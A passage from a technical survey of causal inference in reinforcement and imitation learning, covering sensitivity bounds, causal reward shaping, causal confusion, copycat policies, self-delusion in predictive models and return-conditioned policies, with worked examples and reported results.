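Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, state the limit in terms of odds. An event with probability *p* has odds p ÷ (1 − p). Their sensitivity model says that knowing *u* can change the odds of the action by at most a factor Γ:

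1/Γ ≤ (odds of *a* given *s* and *u*) ÷ (odds of *a* given *s*) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no confounding. If it is 2, the hidden cause can at most double or halve the odds. Writing *p* for P(a | s), which the records reveal, this is the same as

1 + (1/Γ)(1/p − 1) ≤ 1/P(a | s, u) ≤ 1 + Γ(1/p − 1)

The inverse probability in the middle is the weight that would correct the records. A case that the behaviour policy was twice as likely to produce should count half as much. The learner doesn't know the weights, but it can search the permitted ones for those that minimise or maximise the average reward.

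For the coach, *p* is 1/2 and half of the recorded shots score. The calculation gives

1/4 + 1/(4Γ) ≤ P(score | close, do(shoot)) ≤ 3/4 − 1/(4Γ)

With Γ = 1, both ends of the range equal 1/2, the recorded rate. With Γ = 2, the range runs from 3/8 to 5/8. The true value, 1/4, lies outside the range for every finite Γ, because who shoots depends entirely on health, which no finite Γ allows. A sensitivity model's range is sure to contain the true value only if the assumed limit is high enough.

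Hidden causes are harder to handle in sequences of decisions, because the errors can multiply. If every cause of the decisions is recorded, one can estimate a new policy's return by taking a weighted average of the returns of the recorded episodes. Each episode's weight is a product of ratios, one per decision, and each ratio is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's. With a hidden cause, each ratio may be wrong by a factor of up to Γ. Over ten decisions with Γ = 1.5, the product could be too small by a factor of about 58.

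Namkoong and colleagues respond by allowing confounding at only one decision. They argue that this fits cases in which an expert makes the first choice for unrecorded reasons and everyone then follows a protocol. In treating sepsis, for instance, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the first antibiotics, while later steps depend on recorded vital signs. Their model, which is related to Kallus and Zhou's, compares the odds under two values of the hidden cause. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), their comparisons of policies in simulated sepsis and autism care still held with Γ above 5, whereas the bounds became uninformative near 1.5 when every decision could be confounded.

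Kallus and Zhou keep confounding at every step but assume that past actions don't influence the confounder. It could be a patient's social background, or a fresh random draw each time. Instead of multiplying ratios, they use a single weight w(s), which says how much more often the new policy visits state *s* in the long run than the behaviour policy does. The new policy's long-run average reward is then the average of w(s) times the reward in *s*. The weights must satisfy a balance condition for each next state *k*:

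w(k) = E[π(a | s) w(s) ÷ P(a | s, u) | s′ = k]

The hidden probability appears here too, so the learner searches for the lowest and highest average reward that the probability's permitted values allow. Kallus and Zhou prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the records and the assumptions.

Sharp bounds can still be wide. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) computes bounds that are provably tight for its own model, and finds that they move further from the unconfounded value as the number of steps grows. Kallus and Zhou's bounds do the same in that test but are much looser. The growth comes from the problem itself, since a hidden cause that acts many times can distort the estimate more than one that acts once.

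### Bounds that assume nothing about the confounder

The last remedy places no limit on the confounder. It needs only a lowest and a highest possible reward, *c* and *b*. The economist Charles Manski's idea is to divide the cases in state *s* into those where the behaviour policy chose *a* and those where it did something else. The records give the average reward in the first part. In the second part, the reward that *a* would have brought could be anything from *c* to *b*:

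P(a | s) E[r | s, a] + (1 − P(a | s)) c ≤ E[r | s, do(a)] ≤ P(a | s) E[r | s, a] + (1 − P(a | s)) b

Half of the hockey players near the goal shoot, and half of those shots go in. Ordering every player to shoot would give a scoring rate of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4 if none of the players who held back would have scored, and 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 if all of them would have. The ends of the sensitivity range approach these two values as Γ grows without bound.

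The true value is 1/4, at the bottom of the range, because the players who held back were all unwell. In the variant where health doesn't affect scoring, the true value is 1/2, which is also in the range. The range's width is the share of players who did something else, multiplied by b − c. More records make the estimates of the two ends more precise but do not narrow the range.

### Turning bounds into a shaping reward

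A wide range is a poor basis for a final decision, but it can still tell a learner where to look first. Li and colleagues use this idea to speed up online learning. They put the upper bounds for the reward and the next state into the Bellman equation and obtain what they call the causal Bellman optimal equation. In its form for unlimited horizons, it reads

V̄(s) = max over *a* of { P(a | s) [E[r | s, a] + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̄(s′)] + (1 − P(a | s)) [b + γ max V̄(s′)] }

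where the sum and the last maximum run over next states. The first part is ordinary Q-learning's calculation, weighted by how often the demonstrator took the action. The second part covers the times when the demonstrator did something else. It assumes that *a* would then have earned the highest possible reward and led to the best state anywhere. The result V̄ is at least as high as the value of the best policy that can't see the confounder.

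This bound can be much too high. In the hockey example, if health is drawn afresh at each step to fit the model, and we ignore actions that never occur in the records, the equation gives a value of 2 for being close to the goal. But no attack can score more than once, and the best the coach can achieve is 1/4. The bound is so high because it allows a player to score a goal and still be close to the net afterwards.

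The learner doesn't treat V̄ as the truth. It uses V̄ as a potential, written φ, in a technique called reward shaping, which adds a term to each reward during online learning:

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Shaping adds a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a penalty for moving to one with a lower potential. Over an episode, the terms cancel in pairs. If the potential is zero at the end, only −φ of the starting state remains, which the agent's actions can't change. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policy is best. A bad potential can slow learning, but the learner can still correct for it through its own experience, while an agent that only copied the records could not.

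If several demonstrators supplied records, each set of records gives its own upper bound, and Li and colleagues take the lowest. They then run an online algorithm that tries actions with uncertain values and caps each state's estimated value at its potential. They prove a limit on the algorithm's regret. For the actions that the potential helps rule out, this limit grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth.

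The theorem takes a maximum over every action, including those missing from the records, for which the bound is uninformative. The algorithm skips the missing actions, so its potential may be too low when the best action is one that nobody tried. For the walking robot, Li and colleagues report potentials of 9.5 when it is stable and 9.0 when it is unstable, though their appendix gives 9.3 and 7.6. In both pairs, the stable state correctly has the higher potential, but 9.5 and 9.3 are both below the 10 that a stable robot can earn under the stated rules.

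Li and colleagues tested the method in small grid mazes where wind blows the agent off course. Each maze had three demonstrators that could sense the wind, which the learner could not. In the mazes with lava, one demonstrator took a long, safe route, while another crossed near the lava only when the air was still. The second demonstrator's records make the crossing look safe, but a learner that tries it without sensing the wind will often be blown into the lava. The table shows the share of states in which the learned policy chose the best action. BCQ is an offline learning algorithm that assumes no confounding.

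| Method | Empty maze | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava with coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with causal upper bound | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Shaping with lowest recorded value | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Shaping with highest recorded value | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Shaping with average recorded value | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Shaping with BCQ | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
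| BCQ alone | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| No shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

In the empty maze, where misjudging the wind does little harm, the other kinds of shaping do about as well as the causal bound or better. Near lava, the causal bound does clearly better. The unshaped algorithm in the bottom row is a poor baseline for judging shaping because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates that are far too high for these mazes.

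### Robots with missing sensors

In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) extend the method from grid mazes, which have few enough states to list, to simulated robots, whose joint angles and movements vary continuously. They made 18 confounded versions of six standard tasks by removing one or more sensor readings. Four of the tasks involve walking, running or hopping, and two involve a robotic hand. The demonstrators still had all the sensors, and their records contained two to four million steps per task.

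In a continuous space, the probability of any exact action is zero, and nobody can search every state for the best one. Juliani and colleagues therefore train neural networks to approximate the equation. They use a density in place of the probability of an action, an average over the demonstrators' actions in place of the best action, and a good state near the current one in place of the best state anywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the result is still an upper bound.

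The online learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control. Juliani and colleagues compared their shaping with plain SAC, SAC with memory, and shaping based on two methods that don't account for confounding. CQL learns cautious action values from the records, and T-REX infers a reward function from demonstrations. All the online learners lacked the same sensors. The scores below are relative to plain SAC over the 18 versions, and the last column averages the middle half of the scores.

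| Method | Mean | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CQL shaping | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| T-REX shaping | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SAC with memory | 1.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Causal shaping | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Causal shaping reached a higher best return than plain SAC in 15 of the 18 versions, though often by less than the variation between runs. On average, its best return was 1.29 times plain SAC's, but this falls to 1.14 without one version where the score rose from 372 to 1,442. The clearest success was a one-legged hopper that couldn't sense its thigh angle, where plain SAC scored 1,450 and causal shaping 2,762. A hopper with every sensor scored 3,500. When the hopper lost all four of its position readings, neither method learned to hop. Shaping sometimes sped up learning more than it improved the final result. With shaping, a hopper that couldn't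 sense its forward speed passed 3,000 after about 400,000 steps, while plain SAC took almost 900,000 to reach a similar level.

SAC with memory did best in five versions, including all three with the running robot, but learned almost nothing useful in several others. With one sensor missing, the running robot scored 7,957 with memory and about 2,050 with causal shaping. The success of memory suggests a mismatch between these tasks and the theory. In the confounded MDP, the hidden cause at each step is independent of earlier ones, but a joint angle depends on what it was a moment ago. An agent with memory can partly infer the missing reading from earlier observations, so the confounder is no longer fully hidden.

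For each task, Juliani and colleagues multiplied the shaping term by whichever of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 worked best, while plain SAC had no such setting to tune. They chose 0.001 for the running robot and the four-legged one. According to their list of settings, the shaping term had a discount of 1 and the learner a discount of 0.99. With different discounts, the shaping terms don't cancel exactly, which leaves a small bonus for staying in states with high potential. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged therefore doesn't strictly cover these runs.

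### When the bounds can't choose an action

One valid criticism of these remedies is that the records can't confirm their assumptions. The two versions of the hockey example produce identical data, and no test on those data could show whether Γ should be 1 or 100, or whether an instrument affects the outcome other than through the action.

Second, bounds without such assumptions are often too wide to help. Namkoong and colleagues say that Manski's bounds are too conservative to show that one action is better than another. This is easy to prove for a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1. The upper bound for action *a* is at least the share of cases in which the behaviour policy did something else. The lower bound for any other action is at most the share of cases in which the policy took that action, and those cases are among the ones in which it didn't take *a*. So no action's upper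 bound falls below another's lower bound. In the hockey records, the bounds on the chance of an immediate goal are 1/4 and 3/4 for an ordered shot and 0 and 1/2 for an ordered pass. The coach knows from the rules of hockey, not from the records, that a pass can't score.

Sensitivity analysis addresses the first point by calculating how much confounding it would take to reverse a decision. Suppose the coach has another play known to score 40% of the time. Shooting looks better, at 50% in the records, and it stays better as long as 1/4 + 1/(4Γ) is above 0.4, or equivalently, as long as Γ is below 5/3. The coach can then ask whether a player's health could change the odds of shooting by more than that factor. Somebody who knows hockey would say that it easily could, and would not trust the recommendation. The analysis doesn't measure the confounding, but it replaces an almost certainly false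 assumption with a question that an expert can try to answer.

The other way to deal with hidden causes is to run a few experiments. If the coach orders 100 shots from close range and a quarter go in, the standard error is about 0.04, small enough to distinguish a scoring rate of 1/4 from 1/2. Bareinboim and colleagues treat combining records with experiments as a separate learning task, causal offline-to-online learning, in which the agent prepares using records and then refines its policy by experiment. Reward shaping with causal bounds is one example.

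Even when bounds from the records don't show which action is best, they can reduce the number of experiments needed. If the bounds show that shots score at most 75% of the time, and trials have shown that another play scores 80% of the time, the coach doesn't need to test shots. The bounds are narrowest for the actions the demonstrator took most often, so new trials add the most information about actions the demonstrator rarely took. Those actions may also be the most dangerous to test, since a doctor who never gives a certain drug to a certain kind of patient may have a good reason that isn't in the records.

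## Policies trained to predict actions or outcomes

Q-learning and related methods use records to estimate what each action is worth. A simpler approach is to train a network to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation, and then take the action it predicts. This method, called behavioural cloning, is the basic form of imitation learning and needs neither rewards nor trials. In a common variation, the network also receives the return that followed each recorded action, so that a user can later ask for a high return. Developers first train language models in a similar way, to predict the next word of texts that people wrote.

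A policy trained to predict actions or outcomes can fit its training data almost perfectly and still act badly. An imitator may respond to something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. A model that generates a sequence of actions may treat its own last action as evidence about a fact that only the expert knew. A policy conditioned on a high target return may copy risky actions that succeeded by luck. Fixing one of these errors may not fix the others.

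### The light on the dashboard

The earlier example of the car's own brake light comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks are trained to drive from the same recordings, but one receives images of the road and the dashboard, where the light is, while the other receives only the road. Both predict the driver's braking well, but the network with more information drives worse. In the recordings, a lit brake light is a very reliable sign of braking. When the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so a network that relies on the light will not stop for a pedestrian.

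Only some of the inputs cause the expert's action. The previous state and action influence all the current inputs, so even an input that doesn't affect the expert can be correlated with what the expert does. These correlations change when the imitator takes over, because its actions replace the expert's.

The network with the dashboard passes Schulte and Poupart's test, because its input also includes the pedestrian and so it could have carried out the driver's policy. The test checks whether a learner's records show the effects of an action, but an imitator has to find the action's causes.

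With enough varied data, the light would do no harm. Given everything the driver responded to, the light adds no information, and the best possible prediction ignores it. The trouble is that recordings seldom show the light and the real causes coming apart. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, make the point with a linear model of a robot that learns to reach for a cup. Suppose a bowl always stands beside the cup, and we measure the two positions so that the fixed gap between them drops out. Cup and bowl then have the same coordinate in every demonstration, and any rule of the form

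reach = w × cup + (1 − w) × bowl

fits the data perfectly. If the robot has learned *w* = 1/2, and somebody puts the cup at 30 cm and the bowl at 50 cm, the hand goes to 40 cm and closes on nothing. More demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup would not help, since they fit every value of *w* equally well.

To see how often this happens, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard tasks. The tasks were driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Networks trained with and without the previous action all predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the networks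 that saw the previous action scored lower than the others even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

The same pattern appears without an artificial addition. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a history of the car's positions. The history improved prediction on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When driving, the network with the history went a little over half as far as the one without it, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but every driving measure was worse with the history.

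The error is hard to catch with the usual check in machine learning, testing a network on data it hasn't seen, because held-out recordings of the same expert contain the same correlations. An intervention would expose it, such as switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the expert brakes.

De Haan and colleagues propose an efficient form of this experiment as a remedy. They multiply the inputs by a mask of zeros and ones, which hides some of them, and train one network on randomly chosen masks. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, so the network contains a policy for each guess about which inputs matter. They then run the network with a different mask in each episode and use a linear regression to find which inputs raise the return. On the hill car and the hopper, a few tens of episodes were enough to identify the correct inputs and perform nearly as well as the networks that had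 never seen the previous action. For the games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then matched the unconfounded networks on Pong and UpNDown, and improved on Enduro. However, the imitator now needs trials and a score for each of them, which imitation was supposed to avoid.

### Repeating the last action

Policies trained by imitation so often rely on the previous action that this error has its own name, the copycat problem. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, illustrate it with a car at a red light. The driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates for the rest of the recording. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only in the frame where the driver starts to accelerate, so on a 100-frame recording it is about 99% accurate. When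 this policy drives, it brakes at the red light and then keeps repeating its own braking, so the car stays stopped after the light turns green.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can infer the expert's last action from recent observations. Two successive video frames are usually enough. They tested this on six simulated robots, hiding the velocities and giving each imitator its last two observations. They measured how well a small network could predict each expert's and imitator's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The imitators were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks. The prediction error was 8 times smaller for the imitating hopper than for its expert, and 38 times smaller for the humanoid. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some two-legged runners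 never started to move.

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues train two networks against each other. The first compresses recent observations into features, from which a policy predicts the next action. The second is trained to recover the previous action from those features, and the first is trained to prevent this. The second network also receives the next action as input. Otherwise, the first would have to discard everything connected with the previous action, including information the policy needs to predict the next one. They also add noise to the features so that the features retain only the most useful information.

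The walking robot's return rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with its expert's 2,428. The hopper's rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with its expert's 1,780. The humanoid's rose only slightly, from 565 to 671, far below its expert's 4,963. Wen and colleagues say the method did not yet help much when the input was images.

A policy can predict the expert's actions less accurately and still perform better. In one of their checks, a version without the added noise, the hopper's error in predicting the expert's next action was ten times that of ordinary cloning, but its return was more than twice as high, at 683.

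If the expert is available, DAgger is a more direct remedy. The imitator acts, and the expert labels the resulting situations with what it would have done. The data then include cases in which the previous action was a mistake by the imitator that the expert would not have repeated. With 1,000 such labels, the walking robot reached 2,170.

### Asking the expert what matters

Two methods from 2025 collect more information from the expert during the demonstration. The first relies on people looking at what they are responding to. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,160 minutes of eye movements from people playing 15 Atari games. They turned each gaze point into a blurred spot on the image, adding fainter spots for the moments before and after. Training penalizes the network when the parts of the image that activate it most differ from the parts the player looked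 at. Once trained, the network doesn't need gaze data.

Averaged over the games, GABRIL scored 13.0% more than plain cloning. In versions with the previous action printed on the screen, the gain was 27.1%. A rival method called OREO, which hides randomly chosen objects from the network during training, also gained 13.0% in the ordinary games but only 11.3% in the altered ones. That is the result one would expect if gaze helps by steering the network away from a misleading number that players have no reason to look at. In a driving simulator, the gains were 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. (The 179% in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods, so it does not mean that scores nearly tripled.)

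Using gaze solved only part of the problem. In the game DemonAttack, printing the previous action on the screen cut plain cloning's score from 734 to 263, and GABRIL raised it only to 437. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design the method for the copycat problem. A player's gaze can show that a number in the corner is irrelevant, but a network can still work out the last action by comparing two frames.

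In CIVIL, the method from the cup-and-bowl example, the teacher shows the robot what matters by sticking small markers on the important objects and saying what they are doing, as in "pick up the cup". The robot learns to extract the marked positions from its camera images, and a segmentation program blacks out everything the teacher neither marked nor mentioned. A second network then learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or speech.

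Dai and colleagues taught a simulated arm to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up a block from the middle as well, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. CIVIL also trained on extra images of randomly arranged tables, labelled with the block's position but without any demonstrated action. Part of its advantage may come from these labels, which could have taught it what a block in the middle looks like.

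They also ran a test in which ten people each had five minutes to teach a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Explaining with markers and speech left time for about 9 demonstrations instead of 11. Robots trained with the explanations succeeded in over 77% of trials, against about 40% for plain cloning. Each figure comes from only 27 trials (three trained networks, each tested on nine table arrangements), but the gap is large, and the explanations seem to have helped more than two extra demonstrations would have.

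### When a model treats its own action as evidence

In these examples, the imitator could usually see all or most of what the expert was responding to. If the expert knows something the imitator can't see, the imitator makes a different error that no amount of data removes.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not θ.

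As a predictor, the model is faultless. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When it sees the expert open box 1, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

So it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right every time.

When the model has to act, it picks a box according to its predictions, so it is equally likely to pick either one. If it picks box 1 and continues to predict as before, it applies the same formula to its own choice and predicts that the prize is in box 1. It would have predicted box 2 with equal certainty if it had picked that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

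The calculation goes wrong in the factor for the action. The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that somebody who knows θ would open box 1. The model chose without knowing θ, so its probability of opening box 1 was some number *q* that is the same in both cases. Treating the action as an intervention puts *q* in both places:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × q) ÷ (1/2 × q + 1/2 × q) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

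The model now gets no information from its own choice about where the prize is, although it still gets some from the contents of the opened box. The hockey coach needed the same correction, but the model has to apply it to each of its own actions as it goes along.

With a single choice, the delusion does no harm, because both boxes are equally good guesses. It does more harm when later choices depend on earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but is careless, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

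When the model pulls an arm, a payout is three times as likely if that arm is the best one, and a failure is a third as likely. If the model also counts the pull itself as evidence, it multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any one of the others, by a further 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. The table shows how these odds change after each pull.

| Result of the pull | Own action counted as evidence | Own action treated as an intervention |
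|---|---|---|
| Payout | × 18 | × 3 |
| No payout | × 2 | × 1/3 |

In the middle column, the odds that an arm is best rise even when pulling it gives no reward. If all five arms start out equally likely to be best, one unrewarded pull raises that arm's probability from 1/5 to 1/3, when it should lower it to 1/13. The model is then more likely to pull the same arm again, which raises the probability further.

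Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of updating. When the model counted its own actions as evidence, it chose the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 in one run, even though that arm gave a reward only five times. It settled on a different wrong arm in another run and found the best arm in the third. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried more arms at first and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs. Six short runs can only illustrate the effect, which is explained by the factors in the table.

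The correction requires knowing that θ influenced the expert's choice, which the records don't show. Ortega and colleagues describe a way to train a network to make this correction automatically. The network predicts what the expert would do, picks an action from that prediction, and continues from its own action. The expert, who knows θ, then says what they would have done, and the network learns from that answer. The procedure resembles DAgger, but here the expert must be present. With recordings alone, training stops as soon as the network picks a different action from the recorded one, because the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recording that begins with the network's action isn't a reliable substitute, because it may come from a case with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

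They argue that language models face the same difficulty. People write with knowledge that isn't in the text, so a name in a human-written sentence is evidence that the writer had a reason to use it. If a model guesses a name and then reads it back as part of the text, it treats the guess as such evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses the author of a research paper and then repeats the guess with growing confidence.

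The wrongly counted evidence makes little difference if the model's other observations soon reveal the hidden fact. By this argument, an agent that runs its own program and reads the error messages should be less affected than one that writes a biography from memory.

### Further training on the model's own attempts

Douglas and colleagues tested whether a model can lose its delusions without an expert's help. They built a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to match a code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are chosen at random each time. The demonstrators know the whole code and always succeed. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the demonstrators' games. In those games, whenever a demonstrator has set one of the last five switches, it is in the right position.

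When the model played, it could only guess the last five digits, but it still predicted success. Douglas and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, to measure the gap between its predicted chance of success and the true chance. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after they trained the model further on its own games, which they relabelled as failures when the lock stayed shut.

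The model's play hardly changed. It opened 16.3% of the locks before the further training and 17.1% after. Knowing that a guess may be wrong helps only if the player then tries other combinations, and the model evidently did not learn to do that much more often. The demonstrations still helped, since a model trained on random games without them opened only 0.05% of the locks.

The result suggests one reason why language models become more reliable after their first stage of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on its own answers. Its guesses in that data are often wrong, so a confident statement is no longer a sign of hidden knowledge. However, the padlock model had only three layers, and Douglas and colleagues propose testing full-scale language models next. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement in real assistants comes from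 this mechanism and how much from the rewards themselves.

### Asking for a high return

The remaining error can occur even when the learner sees everything the demonstrator saw. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer. To use it, one enters a high return as the target and carries out the action that the network predicts. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained network chooses actions with probability

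P(a | s, R) = P(R | s, a) × P(a | s) ÷ P(R | s)

where P(a | s) is the behaviour policy. An action scores well here if it often produced exactly the target return. Its other results don't count.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) has a simple example in which setting a high target return for a policy leads to poor results. One action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 10. The highest return in the data is 100, and every episode that reached it began with the risky action. A policy with a target of 100 therefore always chooses the risky action, and its average return is 1, whereas the safe action would have given 10.

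A lower target of 10 would have worked, but the user would have to know that in advance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) presents a gambling task in which even the right target fails. The safe action always pays 1. A second action pays 1 half the time and loses heavily otherwise, for an average of −2.5, and a third is also a losing gamble. The demonstrator chose among the three at random.

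The best achievable return is 1, so one asks for 1. In the records, the safe action produced that return every time and the second action produced it half the time, so the policy picks them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

A larger set of records would have the same proportions, so the result would stay at −0.17.

The inference about the two coins in the discussion of time order went wrong for a similar reason. The return depends on both the action and luck, so selecting episodes with a good return makes action and luck appear connected. Among the episodes that earned 1, for example, the second action never lost. Ortega and colleagues see this as another self-delusion, because the user's choice of target gives no information about the luck to come, yet the network conditions on it as if it did.

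In a deterministic environment, repeating the actions that once earned a return will earn it again. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual tests for return-conditioned policies, simulated robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. Early successes on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the policies would do in a conversation or in traffic.

### Which targets a policy can reach reliably

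Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about the targets that do work. Let I(τ) be any feature of an episode τ that one might use as a target, such as its return or its final state. Assume unlimited data and a network that learns the recorded probabilities exactly. Their theorem says that the policy reliably achieves the target *z* if and only if, at every step,

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, I(τ) = z)

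Knowing that an episode reached the target must give no information about how the environment responded to the actions. The return fails this condition as a target in the gambling task, where the second action wins half the time overall but always wins in episodes with a return of 1. A target such as "choose the safe action" meets the condition.

The condition is sufficient, since the selected episodes then have the same dynamics as the real environment. But it isn't necessary, contrary to the theorem. Suppose a player sees a coin land and then presses one of two buttons. After heads, both buttons win, and after tails, only the left one does. If the recorded players pressed at random, two-thirds of the wins followed heads, so winning carries information about the coin and so violates the condition. Yet a policy trained on these records and conditioned on winning will press left after tails,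 and will therefore always win. The condition thus rules out some targets that are harmless because the agent can respond to chance events before the outcome is settled.

Paster and colleagues use the condition to design a method called ESPER, which replaces each episode's return with an average from which luck has largely dropped out. It first sorts the episodes into clusters, using a network that minimises

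−β₁ log P(action | state, cluster) + β₂ log P(next state | history, action, cluster)

where β₁ and β₂ set the weight of the two terms. The first term rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions. The second penalises clusters that help a rival network to predict what the environment did next. An episode's cluster should therefore reflect how the agent behaved and not how lucky it was. ESPER then computes the average return in each cluster and trains a policy to predict actions from the state and that average. In the gambling task, a good set of clusters has one for each action, and only the cluster for the safe action has an average of 1. A target of 1 now leads to the safe action every time.

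The comparison below uses the best target for each conditioned policy. The figures are average returns over three training runs. The highest possible return in every task is 1. CQL is the cautious value-learning method from the robot experiments with missing sensors.

| Task | Conditioned on the return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
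| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes neglects the rightmost column, and one of the recorded players always played in that column. That player won when the opponent was careless, so the records contain many lucky wins from a poor strategy. In the simplified version of 2048, the player merges numbered tiles and receives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. Training the return-conditioned policy on all five million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve it, while ESPER came closer to its targets.

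For Connect Four, Paster and colleagues give the return-conditioned policy 0.8 in their table but say in their text that it could not exceed 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of the games. ESPER does best in either case, but CQL does worse than return conditioning if the first figure is right and better if the second is.

CQL learns offline and scores perfectly on the gambling task, so the problem comes from training policies by prediction, not from offline learning in general. A method that estimates Q averages over an action's good and bad outcomes, so it does not overvalue a gamble that happened to turn out well. People choose return-conditioned policies because they are simpler to train, but ESPER loses some of that simplicity. Paster and colleagues warn that its adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and that the clusters can differ from run to run.

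### Controlling only what the agent can control

Yang and colleagues raise two objections to ESPER. First, it checks whether the clusters reveal the next state but not whether they reveal a random reward. Second, it still gives the policy a number as its target, and that number doesn't distinguish between two strategies with the same average return. If going left around a lake and going right around it both have a return of 10, a policy with a target of 10 may switch back and forth between them.

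Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, keeps the description of the strategy instead of reducing it to a number. A network summarises the later part of each episode in a variable *z*, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and *z*. The summary has to satisfy two constraints at every step:

MI(r ; z | history, s, a) = 0

MI(s′ ; z | history, s, a) = 0

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The constraints require *z* to contain no information about the reward or the next state beyond what the history, the state and the action already provide. It may still contain information about which actions the agent went on to take. In practice, Yang and colleagues train the network with a penalty that pushes the mutual information towards zero.

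Another network learns V(z), the average return of episodes with a given summary. To act, the agent samples many values of *z* and follows the one with the highest V(z). In the example with the guaranteed reward of 10, the gamble's summary can't include whether the gamble won, so V is 1 for the gamble and 10 for the safe action.

Yang and colleagues prove that the method is consistent, meaning that V(z) equals the return the policy gets when it follows *z*. The proof assumes perfect training and constraints that hold exactly. It also assumes that rewards and next states have the same probabilities in the records as in the environment when the learner acts. Confounded records violate this last assumption. In the expert's records of the two boxes, a prize follows every choice, so the constraints hold trivially and V is 1 for both boxes. A policy that follows either summary wins only half the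 time, because removing luck from the target does not give the policy the expert's knowledge.

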